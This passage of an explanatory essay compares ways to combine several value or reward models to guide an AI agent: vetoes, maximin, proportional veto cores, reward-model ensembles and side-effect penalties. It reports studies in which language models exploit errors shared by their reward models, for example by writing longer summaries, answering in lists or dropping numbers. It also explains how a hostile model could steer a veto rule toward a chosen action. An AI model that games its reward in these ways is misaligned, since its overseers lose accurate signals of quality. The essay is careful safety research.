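plus any constant error that affects all the candidates equally. Correlated errors keep *v* high. If the judges' errors have equal variance and *n* judges are worth *n*<sub>eff</sub> independent ones, *v* falls only by a factor of *n*<sub>eff</sub>. The bound is then the same as for one judge and a search of *K* to the power 1/*n*<sub>eff</sub>. For a search of 10,000 candidates, nine independent judges would reduce the bound to that for one judge and about three candidates. If the nine were as correlated as Kohli's, they would reduce it only to that for one judge and about 68.

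Looking for disagreement among the models won't reveal an error they all share. If every model overrates concrete structures by 10 points, their scores are the same as if the models were right and concrete structures really were 10 points better. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general, so developers need outside evidence about which actions are good. An outside judge that makes random errors isn't enough to detect a shared error, because the judge's errors look just like an error shared by all the models.

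### The worst of many noisy scores

Maximin can become too cautious as models are added, because the lowest of many noisy scores tends to be very low. If *n* models each score an action at its true value plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected lowest score is about 1.5 standard deviations below the true value for 10 models and 2.5 for 100. Suppose a plan is worth 2 points more than doing nothing, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 point. With 10 models, the plan's expected lowest score is about 0.5 points above the value of doing nothing, so the agent usually chooses the plan. With 100 models, it is about 0.5 points below, so the agent usually does nothing.

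If every plan's scores were equally noisy, adding models would lower each plan's lowest score by about the same amount, and the ranking would stay roughly the same. But scores for unfamiliar plans are usually noisier. For example, a familiar plan might be worth 2 points, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a new one 3 points, with a standard deviation of 1.5. With two models, the new plan has the higher expected lowest score, about 2.2 against 1.7. With ten models, the familiar plan is ahead, by about 1.2 to 0.7. Adding models has made the agent more conservative, even though its developers didn't intend that.

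The tail average described earlier avoids this because it covers a fixed share of the total weight instead of one model. With a tail of 30 percent and equal weights, it settles at about 1.2 standard deviations below the true value as the number of models grows.

### Copies, near-copies and hostile models

It is often unclear what counts as one model. Developers can split an environmental theory into several versions, or train the same network ten times. The rules react to this in different ways:

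| Rule | Exact copies that share the original's weight | Noisy near-copies | One hostile model with a small weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | No effect | More false vetoes | Can block any action |
| Maximin, measured from the default | No effect | Lower worst scores | Can block any action |
| Bargaining from the default | No effect | More excluded actions | Can block any action |
| Robust satisficing | No effect | Little effect | Changes a total by at most its weight |
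| Expected value | No effect | Noise averages out | Can force any choice if scores have no limit |

Exact copies don't change the result in the first column because they split the original's weight between them. In Nash's formula, where the weights are exponents, splitting a weight of 0.3 into two weights of 0.15 leaves the product the same. A copy that has its own full weight can change the result. If the river basin gets a second fairness model, also at 0.3, Nash's solution switches from the city upgrade to the canals. With a second nature model at 0.1, the expected-value rule no longer selects the diversion. Vetoes and worst scores don't depend on weights, so copying a model never adds a veto.

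Near-copies cause more trouble. Suppose ten versions replace the nature model, and each adds independent noise, with a standard deviation of 1 point, to its scores relative to doing nothing. The original model scored the city upgrade at 0.5, so each version has about a 31 percent chance of scoring it below zero, and the chance that at least one does is more than 97 percent. The canals, which scored 1 point, are vetoed 82 percent of the time. Both plans are vetoed about 80 percent of the time, which leaves the agent doing nothing, even though no version contains any new information about rivers.

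A developer can avoid this by averaging the ten versions into one nature model before applying the veto. That works when the versions differ because of noise, but not when they reflect real differences of opinion. The average of a theory that values wild rivers and one that values tidy parks may not represent either.

Hostile models are a danger when outsiders can supply a model or tamper with its training data. Even if a hostile model can only veto actions, it can steer the agent toward a particular action by vetoing everything that ranks above it. This works only if no other model vetoes that action.

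### How many objections should block an action?

Political scientists and economists have studied the same trade-off in human institutions. George Tsebelis analysed governments in terms of veto players, the people or bodies whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Adding a veto player can't make change easier, but it doesn't always make it harder. If the new player's preferences lie between those of existing players, the new player will accept any change that the others accept. Likewise, the number of value models matters less than how much they differ.

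In the 1980s, Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared organisations that accept a project only if every evaluator approves it with organisations that need just one approval. Those that need every approval reject more good projects, while those that need only one accept more bad ones. Sah and Stiglitz also studied committees that require some number of approvals in between. The best number depends on how common bad projects are, how serious each kind of mistake is and how reliable the evaluators are.

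A designer can apply this to vetoes by requiring several objections. Take five independent models with the same error rates as before:

| Objections needed to block | Acceptable action blocked | Catastrophe passes |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 23% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.8% |

Suppose one proposed action in 1,000 is catastrophic, and a catastrophe is 10,000 times as bad as losing a good action. The expected loss per proposal, measured in lost good actions, is then about 0.23 for a single veto, 0.09 if blocking takes two objections and 0.58 if it takes three, so requiring two is best. If only one of the five models objects, the action is less likely to be catastrophic than it was before any model evaluated it. Each model is 16 times as likely to object to a catastrophic action as to an acceptable one, but the lack of objections from the other four is stronger evidence that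 the action is acceptable.

This reasoning fails when the models cover different things. In the river basin, only the nature model objects to the diversion, so requiring two objections would let it through. The agent would also need at least two accurate models, instead of one, to guarantee a limit on its losses.

Grouping the models helps with both problems. Suppose a developer trains five versions each of the welfare, fairness, rights and nature models, and any group can block an action if two of its five models object. An acceptable action is then blocked about 9 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent if any of the 20 models could block it alone. A catastrophe that only the nature models can recognise passes about 0.7 percent of the time, compared with 0.03 percent if one objection were enough. The developer has to choose the groups sensibly, because a model can no longer block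 an action if the rest of its group doesn't object.

### Vetoes in proportion to weight

Another remedy limits how much each model can veto. In the 1980s the economist Hervé Moulin proposed the *proportional veto core*, in which a group of voters can block a share of the options that matches its share of the voting weight. Formally, a group with a share *s* of the weight blocks an option if its members all prefer the same alternatives to it, and those alternatives make up more than a share 1 − *s* of the options. The core is the set of options that no group can block. It is never empty, because adding voters shrinks each one's veto instead of increasing the total.

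In the river basin, the nature model has 10 percent of the weight. To block the diversion alone, it would have to rank more than 90 percent of the options above it. It ranks only four of the five above it, or 80 percent, so it would need more than 20 percent of the weight. If there were 100 plans, it could block the nine it ranked lowest, but the engineers could defeat it by submitting 20 versions of the diversion, more than it could block.

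Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, adapt the idea to an AI whose possible policies can't be listed one by one. They describe each policy by how often it leads the AI to each state and action. All the possible policies then form a geometric shape, and a veto share becomes a share of its volume. One procedure, which they take from earlier work on machine learning, finds a policy in the core, up to a small approximation error:

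1. The first model sets a minimum score that rules out about 1/*n* of the volume, where *n* is the number of models.
2. Each of the others in turn rules out the same amount of what is left.
3. The agent takes the remaining policy with the highest total score.

Each model gets less protection as more are added. With 100 equal models, each can rule out only about 1 percent of the shape's volume by itself. If 2 percent of all policies would be catastrophic and only one model identifies them, that model can't exclude them all. The vetoes don't depend on the units of the scores, and submitting several descriptions of the same policy achieves nothing, because they occupy the same point in the shape.

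Alamdari and colleagues also prove that, however many models there are, some policy scores at least as high on every model as about 37 percent of all policies by volume. This guarantee is modest, since a random policy for running a river basin would probably be terrible. They tested the rule behind it, but not the veto core, in a simulated inspection task with five warehouses. The rule produced much more equal outcomes than maximin or a simple sum, both of which were sensitive to the scale of each agent's rewards.

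A hostile model remains a problem. *Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) shows that a pessimistic voter can manipulate the core efficiently. It also gives a fast algorithm for finding every option in the core.

### Experiments with several reward models

Most of the experimental evidence comes from language models trained or filtered with several reward models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), a large reward model stood in for human judgement, and smaller ones learned from its preferences. In one version, the researchers flipped a quarter of the preference labels to imitate human disagreement. They used five small models to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers. Judging answers by the lowest score, or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement, prevented the decline in true quality that such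 a large search usually causes. The plain average did not prevent it when the labels were noisy.

Coste and colleagues found that combining four models worked noticeably better than combining three, but five did about as well as four in most cases. They expected little benefit from adding more. Their models differed only in the random seeds used for fine-tuning, so this limit may apply only to models this similar.

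Eisenstein and colleagues compared two kinds of five-model ensembles. On a summarisation task, summaries picked by the largest individual reward models beat the original system's summaries 85.3 percent of the time. Averaging five models from one pretraining run raised this to 87.3 percent, and averaging five from separate pretraining runs raised it to 90 percent, so using separate runs mattered about as much as having five models. Using the lowest of the five scores generally worked less well than using their average or median.

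Even the more varied ensembles had shared errors, which further training exploited. A chat assistant began to answer in lists about half the time, although only about 8 percent of the answers in its preference data were lists. Summaries roughly doubled in length, but when the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers to avoid getting them wrong. All the reward models gave these changes higher scores, so no veto would have stopped them.

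In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) consider a language model optimised for the average of *n* reward models drawn from the same source. As *n* grows, the language model's true performance approaches the level it would reach with infinitely many reward models. The remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so quadrupling the number of reward models roughly halves it. If the reward models share a bias, the language model is still optimised for a biased reward, however many are added.

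Other recent experiments also find that the benefit levels off early:

- *POETS* (2026) trains several versions of a language model's output layers, each of which implies a different reward function. Results improved up to eight versions and hardly at all after that.
- In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026), sets of five to ten reward functions gave statistically indistinguishable results on 1,319 school mathematics problems. A set of three did significantly worse.
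- Afrin and Shihab tried all 31 combinations of five judges on similar problems. With 32 candidate answers per problem, all five together chose a correct answer slightly more often than a single judge did on average. Taking the lowest score succeeded 10.8 percent of the time and taking the average 10.0 percent, a difference well within the margin of error.

These studies measure ordinary quality, where an early plateau is unsurprising. They provide little evidence about rare disasters, and a sixth model could be worth adding to guard against those even if it left average quality unchanged. Researchers still use the worst score for this kind of protection. For example, *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains a language model on the lowest reward from an ensemble.

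Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that caution can backfire. They first trained a language model on human preferences, with a weak, medium or strong penalty for departing from its original behaviour. They then trained each version further against the average of three reward models. Their measure of how much the reward overstated true performance rose with the strength of the penalty, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

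The result is a useful warning, but the evidence is thin. The experiment covered only three settings, all with the same number of reward models. The proposed explanation is that a stronger penalty makes the model's answers less varied. But the answers were about equally varied in all three settings, and the proof in the appendix implies the opposite effect. The penalty also applied to the starting model, so the experiment doesn't test vetoes or worst scores.

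### One auxiliary goal instead of many

A method called *attainable utility preservation* suggests that a single extra model can sometimes be enough. The agent gets a set of auxiliary goals, which may be random and need not include anything people want. It loses reward when an action changes how well it could pursue those goals:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

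Here *R* is the reward for the agent's task, *Qᵢ* is how well it could achieve goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ means doing nothing. The hope is that an agent that preserves its ability to pursue many goals will also preserve what people care about. The penalty is an average over the *N* goals, so adding goals doesn't automatically increase it, whereas adding vetoes makes a veto rule stricter.

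Early tests in small grid worlds used many random goals. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, moved to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which living patterns spread and die. The agent's task involved creating or removing certain cells, and the researchers measured how much it disturbed green patterns that its reward ignored. With one auxiliary goal, learned from random exploration, it did the following compared with an ordinary agent:

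| Task | Side effects, as a share of the ordinary agent's |
|---|---:|
| Add cells, easy version | 28% |
| Add cells, more green patterns | 63% |
| Add cells, with random new growth | 39% |
| Remove cells | About 75% |

In the version with random growth it also earned 11 percent more reward. With more green patterns it earned less than the ordinary agent.

Turner and colleagues also tried two, four and eight goals. The results for four and eight surprised them, because in the small grid worlds more goals had reduced side effects without hurting performance. They suspect that one goal is enough because destroying a pattern makes nearly every goal harder to achieve. If so, correlation between the models helps here, since one model can stand in for many. It would not help with a harm that doesn't affect the agent's own options. The strength of the penalty also mattered a great deal, and when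 *λ* was too high the agent stopped moving.

### How many models are worth having?

For a simple veto, the arithmetic gives an answer. Suppose there are already *n* models with a false-veto rate *f* and a miss rate *m*, a proposal is catastrophic with a small probability *p*, and a catastrophe is *L* times as bad as losing a good action. Without shared error, one more model is worth adding if

$$p\,L\,m^n(1-m) > f(1-f)^n$$

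The left side is the expected harm the extra model prevents, and the right side is approximately the expected value of the good actions it blocks. With the earlier figures (*f* = 0.05, *m* = 0.2, *p* = 0.001 and *L* = 10,000), the best number of models is four. If catastrophes are 100 times worse, it rises only to seven, because each extra model has so few cases left to catch. A shared error multiplies the left side by 1 − *q*. This barely changes the best number, but the error leaves a danger that adding more such models can't remove.

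Developers could measure the actual numbers with the kind of simulation described earlier, which plants catastrophic actions and gradually enlarges the search. They would add their models one at a time in random order and record how many acceptable and how many catastrophic actions pass after each addition. They should test models that differ only in their random seeds separately from models with different training data or developers.

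If adding models beyond the fifth no longer reduces the share of catastrophes that get past the veto but still increases false vetoes, more models of the same kind aren't worth adding, and the money would be better spent on a model built from different evidence.
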